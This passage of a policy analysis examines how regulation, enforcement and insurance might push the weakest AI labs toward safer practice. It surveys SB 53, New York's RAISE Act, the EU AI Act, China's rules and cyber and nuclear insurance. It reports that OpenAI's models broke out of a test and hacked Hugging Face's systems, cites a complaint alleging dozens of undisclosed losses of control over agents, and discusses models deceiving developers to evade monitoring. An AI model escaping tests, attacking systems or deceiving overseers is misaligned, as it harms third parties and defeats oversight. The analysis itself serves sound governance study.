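| Credible penalty | Closure, though often late | Fines and publicity | Binding orders, no fines | Depends on the law |
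| No easy exit | Often missing | Mostly present | Present | Weak, especially for open-weight models |

Outsiders can test, without warning the lab, how a released model responds to dangerous requests, but they cannot see how well the lab protects its models from theft or what its unreleased models do during tests. A standard that covers only released models would have missed the Hugging Face accident, because the warning signs were inside OpenAI.

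Frequent inspection should be easier to arrange for AI labs than for firms in most industries. OSHA and its state partners have about one inspector for every 7,000 workplaces. In the later years of the thrift crisis, a supervisor normally handled no more than three thrifts, and at that ratio a regulator could cover 20 labs with seven people. It would need more in practice and might struggle to hire them, since the labs want the same experts and can pay more. A visit every 12 to 18 months would be too rare, because a lab can release several models in that time. Inspecting before a major release or when a lab changes its safeguards would make more sense.

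Fines may be a poor deterrent for the richest labs, which could treat them as a cost of staying ahead. The power to delay a release is probably a more credible deterrent, since even a few weeks matter when competitors are only months behind. That power works less well against an open-weight developer that has already published its model.

Preventing exit is the hardest condition to meet. A country can require foreign labs to follow its rules if they want to sell there, but it has little power over a developer abroad that offers its model as a free download. Labs at home can also seek leniency if they choose their own outside testers, much as banks can by choosing a charter. A regulator could instead assign the testers and rotate them between labs, as bank regulators do with examiners. Comparing different testers' findings on the same lab would then show which testers were too lenient.

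## What AI laws require of the weakest labs

AI labs already face binding safety laws in California, the European Union and China, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. The American laws mainly require a lab to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. They set no minimum level of safety practice, so a weak lab's obligations depend largely on what it has promised.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model, report the most serious safety incidents to the state and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous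 year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments and regularly tell the state about risks from models it uses internally.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It therefore leaves out everyday harms that grow with use, such as sexualised images or bad advice about self-harm.

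| Law | In force | Main duties of the largest labs | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration and incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general |
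| Illinois, SB 315 | From 2027 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Independent auditors |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |
| China's generative AI rules | Since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China |

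New York modelled its law on California's. An amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The office that will oversee the labs made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

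Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks on labs. Its law requires yearly audits of their safety practices, which Edinger (2026) describes in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. New York's bill also had an audit requirement that was later removed.

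The EU's safety duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Labs can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

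The EU's maximum penalty is much larger than California's. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, while the Commission can fine a lab 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. If a lab expects a 50 percent chance of paying California's maximum fine, the fine deters it only from breaches that save less than $500,000. OpenAI has described its new safeguards for training and testing as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research", so neglecting such work probably saves far more than that.

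### Why a weak plan can be legal

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thinks SB 53 sets a very low minimum. He summarizes its requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Suppose two labs each get one score out of 100 for what they promise on safety and another for what they actually do. Lab A promises a lot and falls slightly short, while Lab B promises little and does exactly what it promised.

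| | Promise | Practice | If the law requires each lab to follow its own plan | If the law sets a minimum of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A | 80 | 75 | Breach | Complies |
| Lab B | 20 | 20 | Complies | Breach |

The duty to follow one's own plan penalises the more careful lab but not the laggard, and it gives both a reason to promise less. A lab that promises only what it "may" do, as xAI did in its final framework, can hardly break that promise. SB 53 also lets a lab weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

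SB 53 restricts this freedom a little. A framework has to describe the lab's approach to ten subjects, including how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. But the law doesn't specify how good the approach has to be.

The main argument for starting this way is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes a dilemma in which early rules might lock in ineffective methods and late ones might leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better rules by making labs explain what they do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable defence of the law as a first step, but it doesn't imply that the law will improve the weakest labs in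 the meantime.

The EU's approach is stricter because the AI Act requires labs to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever they have promised, and the Commission can order a lab to restrict or withdraw a model. But under the Code, each lab still decides what level of risk is acceptable and has to justify its choice to the AI Office. The minimum standard will therefore depend on which justifications the office rejects.

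China comes closest to setting a measurable level of safety. Under its national standard for generative AI services, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of test questions that warrant refusal, and at least 90 percent of its sampled answers should be acceptable. The standard is formally voluntary, but it guides the security assessments that services need before launch, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

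These tests, however, cover different dangers, such as incitement to subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy, and they apply to services offered to the public in China. A Chinese lab can pass them and still publish a model that helps criminals abroad. That may be why DeepSeek's models did so badly in the American government's tests.

### Which of the nine labs the laws cover

A standard estimate of the computing used to train a language model is:

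Operations = 6 × parameters the model uses for each token × tokens of training data

DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Later models may be larger, and both laws also count computing that a lab uses to refine a model after its initial training, which this estimate leaves out.

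The table shows how the laws apply to the nine firms in the Safety Index, ordered by their Summer 2026 scores. The signatures are from the list the Commission published in August 2025.

| Firm | SB 53's fuller duties | EU systemic-risk duties | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Signed |
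| Meta | Very probably | Yes | Refused |
| Z.ai | No, revenue too low | Unclear | Not signed |
| Alibaba Cloud | Unclear | Unclear | Not signed |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | Not signed |
| Mistral | No, revenue too low | Probably | Signed |

Labs rarely publish how much computing their newest training runs used, so even some of the definite answers rest on outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4. Revenue is easier to check. Z.ai's listing prospectus gives its 2024 revenue as 312 million yuan, or about $43 million. That would have had to grow more than elevenfold in a year to reach the $500 million threshold. Mistral's revenue was running at about $400 million a year in early 2026, so its 2025 total was probably lower. It could pass $500 million in 2026, and the fuller duties would then apply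 in 2027 if it also trains a large enough model. Alibaba Cloud meets the revenue test through its parent company, but it hasn't published enough about its largest models to show whether it meets the computing test.

Of the four lowest-scoring firms in the Index, only xAI clearly has to meet SB 53's fuller duties. California's legislature intended something like this. It wrote in the law's preamble that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledged that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation. Sparing these companies makes sense if a model's danger depends on how much computing went into it. But the weakest-link rule for deliberate misuse applies to all models capable enough to help, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, so a dangerous model could come from a lab below the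 threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

SB 53 also has a gap for small labs at the frontier. A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations but has revenue under $500 million must report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. A start-up with a very capable model and poor safeguards would therefore not face those fines for hiding an incident.

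### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. California officials said the state's new AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the incident to them because they considered it below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

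SB 53 requires a report in four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a lab loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could have applied. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, not their honesty. It is harder to say whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A reasonable person could think it did, since the models escaped a closed test and attacked another company. But the lab judges this first, and it has an interest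 in concluding that the risk was no higher.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the narrower law was a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required labs to take reasonable care to prevent severe harm, a due-care standard that suits weakest-link risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but now wants to extend it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company asked for mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing, to catch behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The change would cover an incident like the one in July, but it wouldn't help outsiders identify a weak lab, because the state's yearly incident reports, due to start in 2027, will combine the figures and omit the labs' names.

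### Whom the authorities have pursued

Both of the Midas Project's public complaints under SB 53 concern OpenAI. In February it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with a high cybersecurity risk rating, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required these protections only for models that can also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

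The later complaint is easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents for GPT-5.6 or its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53 and points to the assessments it published under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objects that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, though neither this complaint nor the earlier one is a legal finding.

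California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of obstructing the investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, according to the complaint, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

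Bonta brought the case under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, but Bonta has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. Such an order could matter far more to a rich lab than a fine.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that California was singling the company out for a problem every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, although OpenAI's involved far more agents. Fifteen states led by Iowa had also demanded answers from OpenAI in August, and at least eight were already suing it over harm from ChatGPT.

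Authorities have acted against some laggards too, but mostly under general laws. The Canadian findings on Grok concerned privacy, and the Commission opened its January investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's app in January 2025. xAI has gone to court against a different California law, which requires developers to summarise their training data. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, xAI argues that the data are trade secrets and that forced disclosure would amount to taking its property without compensation.

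Enforcement of AI safety promises has concentrated on OpenAI, a visible lab that ranks second of nine. This is partly because OpenAI published detailed promises and disclosed an embarrassing accident, which gave critics something to check. Critics have much weaker evidence for a complaint against a lab that promises and investigates little. SB 53 tries to correct this by protecting employees who report dangers or violations, but it covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Other employees who notice a problem have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

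### Whether the laws have changed the labs

All five American labs in the Index had published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and the legislature described such frameworks in the law's preamble as already an industry best practice. The law mostly turned existing promises into legal duties. At least three of the nine firms in the Index still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, and these must all be among the four foreign firms.

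The timing of some documents suggests that legal deadlines prompted labs to publish them, though in these cases the deadlines seem to have improved practice less reliably. xAI published its final framework in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began, and Anthropic issued a separate compliance document shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its new framework, which uses the same four risk categories as the EU Code, about three months before the Commission gained the power to fine labs. But xAI's final framework dropped the capability thresholds in its draft, and OpenAI has not published the tiers it promised.

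The Safety Index's Winter 2025 edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so its scores can be roughly compared with later ones. By Summer 2026, the five American labs' scores had fallen by 0.08 on average, while those of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had fallen by 0.30. The smaller American decline is consistent with the law helping a little, but the American average includes a 0.22 rise at Meta, which answered the Index's survey for the first time, and a 0.52 fall at xAI, the laggard the law most clearly covers. With only eight firms, which differ in many other ways, the comparison can't show that the law worked, and it gives no sign that SB 53 improved safety practice at the weakest labs.

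Mistral's last place in the Index is more puzzling, because the company is based in Paris, under the broadest AI law in the West, and has signed the full Code. Timing may explain some of this. The Index's evidence cutoff came two months before the Commission could fine anyone, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Mistral's low score may be partly due to the Index's reliance on largely public evidence. Labs send their detailed safety reports to the AI Office and need to publish summaries only where necessary, so Mistral could be doing safety work that doesn't raise its score. The Index also grades things the AI Act doesn't require, such as research on controlling superhuman AI. Neither point rules out the simplest explanation, which is that Mistral's safety practice is weak and the law has not yet changed it. That explanation will seem much more likely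 if Mistral's next score is still as low after a year in which the Commission could impose fines.

### The case for a stronger minimum

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would go well beyond plans and disclosure. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one.

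Such a law would address two weaknesses of SB 53. An evaluator inside a lab could observe tests of unreleased models, which is where the Hugging Face incident began. A rule that bound every close competitor would remove the main reason Anthropic gives for not promising to pause alone.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, raised a similar objection to OpenAI's proposal for SB 53. Quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he warned that the extra costs would create a "moat" against smaller developers, but added that the protections might be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued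 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

The objection applies more strongly to some parts of Amodei's plan than to others. Evaluators and outside tests burden small labs most, but a compulsory wait mainly hurts the leaders, because the labs behind them can catch up in the meantime. A government could pay for evaluators, or exempt small firms whose models are not capable enough to be dangerous. Exempting every firm with low revenue, as SB 53 does for its fuller duties, protects small competitors but leaves out some of the laggards the law most needs to reach.

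A stronger federal law seems unlikely soon. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a June 2026 order created only a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. xAI is among the labs that have agreed to such testing, which is encouraging, but a lab can leave a voluntary scheme when the results become inconvenient.

### Labs in other countries

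One proposal for reaching labs abroad is to make access to a large market depend on certification. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries rather than firms. A country would pass if it enforced agreed safety standards on its own labs. Participating countries would neither import AI products from countries that failed nor export specialised AI chips to them.

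Aviation has a similar arrangement. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new services to the United States. This gives foreign governments a commercial reason to improve their weakest airlines, and American inspectors do not have to visit each airline.

A ban on uncertified AI would work much better against everyday harms than against criminal misuse. In the earlier invented example of five firms, suppose Firm 5 is abroad and a ban moves its 10 million users to Firm 1, which has a tenth of its harm rate. Everyday harms fall by 90 a year. But if Firm 5's model is free to download, criminals can ignore the ban, and 80 of every 100 misuse attempts still succeed. Unlike an airline, which has to land its planes in the country that bans it, an open-weight developer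 needs no permission from the countries where people use its model.

Export controls on chips could restrain such a developer before it trains the model. They would become less effective as uncertified countries learned to make their own chips, and they would restrict careful labs in those countries as much as careless ones. Certification also needs enough large markets to take part. If only the United States refused uncertified models, a lab could still sell them everywhere else, and its government would have much less reason to supervise it.

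## Whether insurance improves the weakest firms

An insurer has a direct reason to find careless firms, because it pays for their accidents. It can charge a risky firm more, make cover conditional on measures such as multi-factor authentication, or inspect the firm and tell managers what to fix. It can also exclude some kinds of loss from the policy or refuse to insure the firm. Allianz, for example, turned away an airport that did not use multi-factor authentication for remote access and managed its backups badly, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the insurance industry's own association.

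### When a discount pays for a safety measure

Suppose a firm has a 5 percent chance each year of a cyberattack that would cost it $1 million, and its insurance would pay $600,000 of that. A security measure costing $20,000 a year would cut the chance to 2 percent. A firm that cares only about money will buy the measure if:

saving on the premium + expected saving on uninsured losses > cost of the measure

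| Situation | Saving on premium | Saving on uninsured losses | Total saving | Does the measure pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No insurance | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Insurer ignores security | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | No |
| Insurer gives a small discount | $5,000 | $12,000 | $17,000 | No |
| Discount matches the fall in risk | $18,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | Yes |

If the insurer ignores security, the firm has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard. A discount of more than $8,000 would make the measure pay for itself, but even the full discount only restores the incentive the firm had before it bought insurance. To make a laggard safer than it would have been without insurance, the insurer has to add something else, such as knowledge of which measures work or a minimum standard for cover.

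Actual discounts seem to be small. For *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore (2020) interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, who decide whom to insure and at what price. The underwriters gave discounts for good security overall but could not say what any single measure was worth. Woods and Moore conclude that most measures cost far more than they save in premiums. They also cite an analysis of pricing formulas that insurers had filed with US regulators. Security was not a factor in 45 percent of those formulas.

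More recent data point the same way. Pain and Romanosky's report includes a study by Dingchen Ning, who used a large American broker's records from 2019 to 2022. Firms' security scores from outside scanning companies had no meaningful effect on their premiums. Insurers limited their risk mainly by capping payouts, especially for large firms. But Ning found no sign that firms became riskier after buying insurance, so the moral hazard in the example may be weak in practice. The caps could be one reason, since they leave firms with much of the loss.

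### How laggards escape

A laggard can go without insurance. Summerfield, in *Cyber competition must not weaken underwriting discipline*, cites market data suggesting that only about 20 percent of small and medium-sized British firms buy cyber cover.

A laggard that wants insurance can look for a lenient insurer. Woods and Moore report that brokers send applicants to the insurers with the least demanding applications. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain little by negotiating a cheaper policy with stricter security requirements. The payment card industry avoided this problem by agreeing on one security standard for all merchants, but insurers that did the same would probably break competition law.

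Once a firm has a policy, it faces little pressure to keep its promises to the insurer. Insurers seldom refuse to pay a claim over a broken promise, perhaps because customers would stop trusting them to pay. In one exception, Columbia Casualty refused to pay Cottage Health System, which, contrary to what it had told the insurer, had left factory settings in place and used software too old for security updates.

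In Ning's study, riskier firms were more likely to buy insurance. This gives some reason for hope, because it means insurers deal with many of the firms that most need to improve. But insurers screened applicants mainly by the firms' own answers to questionnaires, so a laggard could pass by overstating its security. Outside scores may predict claims better.

Some firms could cause far more damage than they could pay for. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so damages above that amount, like fines above it, don't deter it any further. It therefore has little reason to buy insurance for the excess.

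### What happened when insurers became stricter

Insurers became much more demanding after a surge in ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Soft Market Meets Rising Threats* (West, 2026) reports from industry data that the cyber insurance loss ratio in the United States, which compares losses with premiums, rose from 44.6 percent in 2019 to 66.9 percent in 2020. Premium increases peaked at an average of 34.3 percent in the last quarter of 2021. Around the same time, insurers began refusing to quote a price to firms without multi-factor authentication.

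Requiring multi-factor authentication was sensible. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts with suspicious activity and found that those with it were significantly safer, even when the second proof of identity was only a text message. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such systems, but the result is not surprising.

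The new conditions appear to have changed what firms did. *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2023), a study with researchers from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, drew on interviews and a workshop with 96 professionals. It found that stricter insurers had raised the standards firms had to meet before buying cover. But some firms could no longer get suitable insurance, and a few were in industries that insurers avoided however good a firm's security was. A firm below the security poverty line that is refused cover may stay uninsured and unprotected.

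The legal scholar Shauhin Talesh is more sceptical. Talesh's earlier research, based on industry conferences, webinars and marketing documents, described insurers as helping firms comply with privacy law and respond to breaches. Woods and Moore objected that this evidence came from insurers' accounts of themselves. After collecting more data up to 2022, Talesh concluded in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025) that insurers' services for preventing attacks were "largely symbolic". According to the book, competition for customers kept insurers from rewarding good security or punishing bad, and the security scans they relied on were unreliable.

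These accounts partly describe different periods. Talesh's data begin in 2016, when cover was cheap and easy to get, while Mott and colleagues studied the market after ransomware had made insurers cautious. If both are right, insurers improve practice mainly when cover is hard to get.

Cyber insurance is plentiful again. Dyson (2026) reports that prices have fallen worldwide since the third quarter of 2023. By early 2026 they were nearly flat in the United States but still falling by an average of 7 percent in Britain. Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026), a report from a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, attributes the fall to insurers expanding faster than demand and competing for much the same customers.

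Standards for getting cover have slipped too. Summerfield, who runs cyber insurance at Pen Underwriting, writes that some competitors no longer insist on multi-factor authentication and have cut their questionnaires so much that they learn little from the answers. In Insurance Post's *Soft cyber market eroding underwriting discipline*, another underwriter describes colleagues avoiding hard questions for fear of losing business. Both work for firms that would gain if their competitors became stricter. Other insurers told Dyson that they still turn down some risks.

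Yet firms do not seem to have dropped the measures. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) describes data from the broker Marsh on thousands of organisations. Between 2023 and 2025, while insurance prices were falling, the share with software that detects attacks on individual computers rose from 82 to 91 percent, and the share with deadlines for fixing critical flaws rose from 53 to 89 percent. Nearly all used multi-factor authentication. A firm that has installed such a system and trained its staff has little reason to remove it.

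Marsh's figures come from organisations it has assessed, so they probably leave out many of the weakest firms. By contrast, most UK businesses still had no two-factor authentication in 2025. Insurers may have permanently improved security at many of their customers while hardly affecting firms that never applied for insurance.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92 percent figure

Cyber Essentials is a British government certificate for firms that have five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt security updates. Many small firms that earn it get free cyber insurance. Using data from the provider of that insurance, the National Cyber Security Centre reports that certified organisations are 92 percent less likely to make an insurance claim than others. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister presented this figure as proof that the scheme works.

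A lower claim rate among certified firms does not prove that certification prevents claims, because careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose careful firms have a 1 percent chance of making a claim in a year and careless firms a 10 percent chance, and the certificate changes neither. If 95 percent of certified firms are careful but only 20 percent of the others are, the claim rate is 1.45 percent for certified firms and 8.2 percent for the others, which is a difference of 82 percent.

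According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), an earlier figure of 80 percent came from comparing organisations with and without the certificate that had the same insurance policy. This removes differences between policies but not between firms. It may even add a difference between firms, because many certified firms got the policy automatically while uncertified firms had to choose to buy it, and Ning's results suggest that riskier firms are more likely to do so.

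The certificate probably prevents some attacks, since it requires protections that work. Researchers could estimate how many by comparing claims before and after certification at firms that needed the certificate to keep a customer. The minister said that organisations that require the certificate of their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. This is more relevant to laggards, because a supplier under pressure from a customer is less likely to be a firm that was already careful and chose to get certified. However, customers that require the certificate may also be stricter in other ways.

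Even a very effective certificate can't do much for the weakest firms if they don't get one. The Record reports that just over 31,000 organisations held one in early 2024, out of more than five million eligible.

### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to have cover for harm to the public. That cover now has two layers. Each site has $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large power reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a possible surcharge for legal costs. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide more than $15 billion. The operators are not liable beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything further.

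If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the excess would be $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. The owner of the damaged reactor would pay no more of this than the owner of any other reactor, so the shared layer does little to punish a careless operator. It mainly gives the other owners a strong financial reason to worry about the weakest plant.

The limit on liability also means that operators don't pay for the worst accidents. Compensation after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded 10 trillion yen, several times what the American arrangement could provide.

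Nuclear operators insure their own plants largely through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. It covers damage to a plant, decontamination and the cost of replacing lost electricity. NEIL sends its own specialists to check hazards such as fire, and it has used safety evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, when setting premiums. An operator can therefore pay more for poor practice before it has an accident, which is useful because serious accidents are rare.

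Mutual ownership also discourages leniency. A commercial insurer may gain a customer by overlooking poor practice, but if NEIL did so, its own members would share the cost of any resulting losses. In 2013 NEIL agreed to pay a total of $835 million for Crystal River, a Florida plant whose containment building had cracked during work to replace its steam generators. The other members helped bear that cost, and the plant never reopened.

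It is hard to tell how much insurance has improved the weakest nuclear plants, because federal inspectors and the industry body have also pressed them to improve. Nuclear insurance is stronger evidence that insurers can base premiums on inspections than that doing so reduces accidents.

### What insurers offer AI companies

Many insurers are trying to keep AI risks out of their general policies, and a blanket exclusion gives a careful company no advantage over a laggard. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. CSIS calls this regulation by withdrawal,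 since insurers are refusing to cover the risk without setting a standard that would make a company insurable.

Others are selling cover for the same risks. The broker Lockton reports that some insurers now explicitly include certain AI-related events in their cyber policies. A post published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) lists several start-ups in the market, including Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs the post's author.

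AIUC also developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers areas including security, reliability and accountability. A company has outsiders test its agent against the standard, and an insurer can use the results to decide whether to offer coverage. The standard could improve careless businesses that sell customer-service agents, for example, if their customers insist on certification. It is much less likely to improve a frontier lab, whose most serious risks include stolen models and accidents during internal tests.

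The largest labs need far more cover than the market has offered. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance against new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims. Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, five times the higher estimate of OpenAI's cover. A lab that pays its own claims still has a reason to avoid losses, but no insurer inspects it or can refuse to cover it.

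### The case for compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would be most useful for labs that could cause more harm than they could pay for. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would cause $5 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an expected $25 million of damage a year. But the start-up can lose only its $50 million, so the safeguard would save it an expected $250,000 a year, and the start-up has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

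If the law required $1 billion of cover and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the safeguard would cut the premium by $5 million, so the start-up would buy the safeguard. Without it, the premium would be at least $10 million a year, a fifth of the company's assets. A start-up that could afford neither the safeguard nor the higher premium would have to find new investors or close, so the insurer would in effect decide which firms may operate.

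Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, argue that insurance could reward safer AI as Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance rewarded safer buildings in Philadelphia. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC and Trout consults for it, so all three have a stake in the idea. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are more cautious in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Evidence from cyber insurance supports some of their caution, because insurers had many thousands of claims to learn from and still hardly adjusted premiums for security.

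AI insurers have much less data to learn from, especially about disasters. A lab with a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year has a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 99 percent for a lab with a tenth of that risk. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of which lab is safer. An AI insurer would have to base its prices on inspections, as the nuclear insurer NEIL does, but nuclear inspectors know much more about what makes a plant safe than anyone knows about what makes a frontier lab safe.

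The worst losses may also be too large for any insurer. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* points out that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and cause losses beyond what any plausible policy would cover, so the developer has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that point. The article proposes punitive damages, which make a company pay more than the cost of the harm it caused. If courts imposed them after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic, a developer that was still solvent would pay for some of the risk it had created.

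A shared layer of insurance, like the one under the Price-Anderson Act, could provide more cover than a single insurer. With only five labs, each would pay a fifth of any loss above the responsible lab's own cover, so the careful labs would have a very strong reason to demand better practice from the laggard. This would also give them influence over a competitor's costs, and perhaps access to its secrets, so a regulator would probably have to oversee the inspections.

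Compulsory insurance would still depend on liability law. In comments published by LawAI, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold argue that insurance alone will not make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. If the developer of an open-weight model owes nothing when a criminal misuses a downloaded copy, its insurer owes nothing either, and neither has a financial reason to improve the model's safeguards. Compulsory insurance would also be as hard to impose on foreign open-weight developers as other national rules are.

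## Whether industry commitments and peer pressure improve the weakest firms

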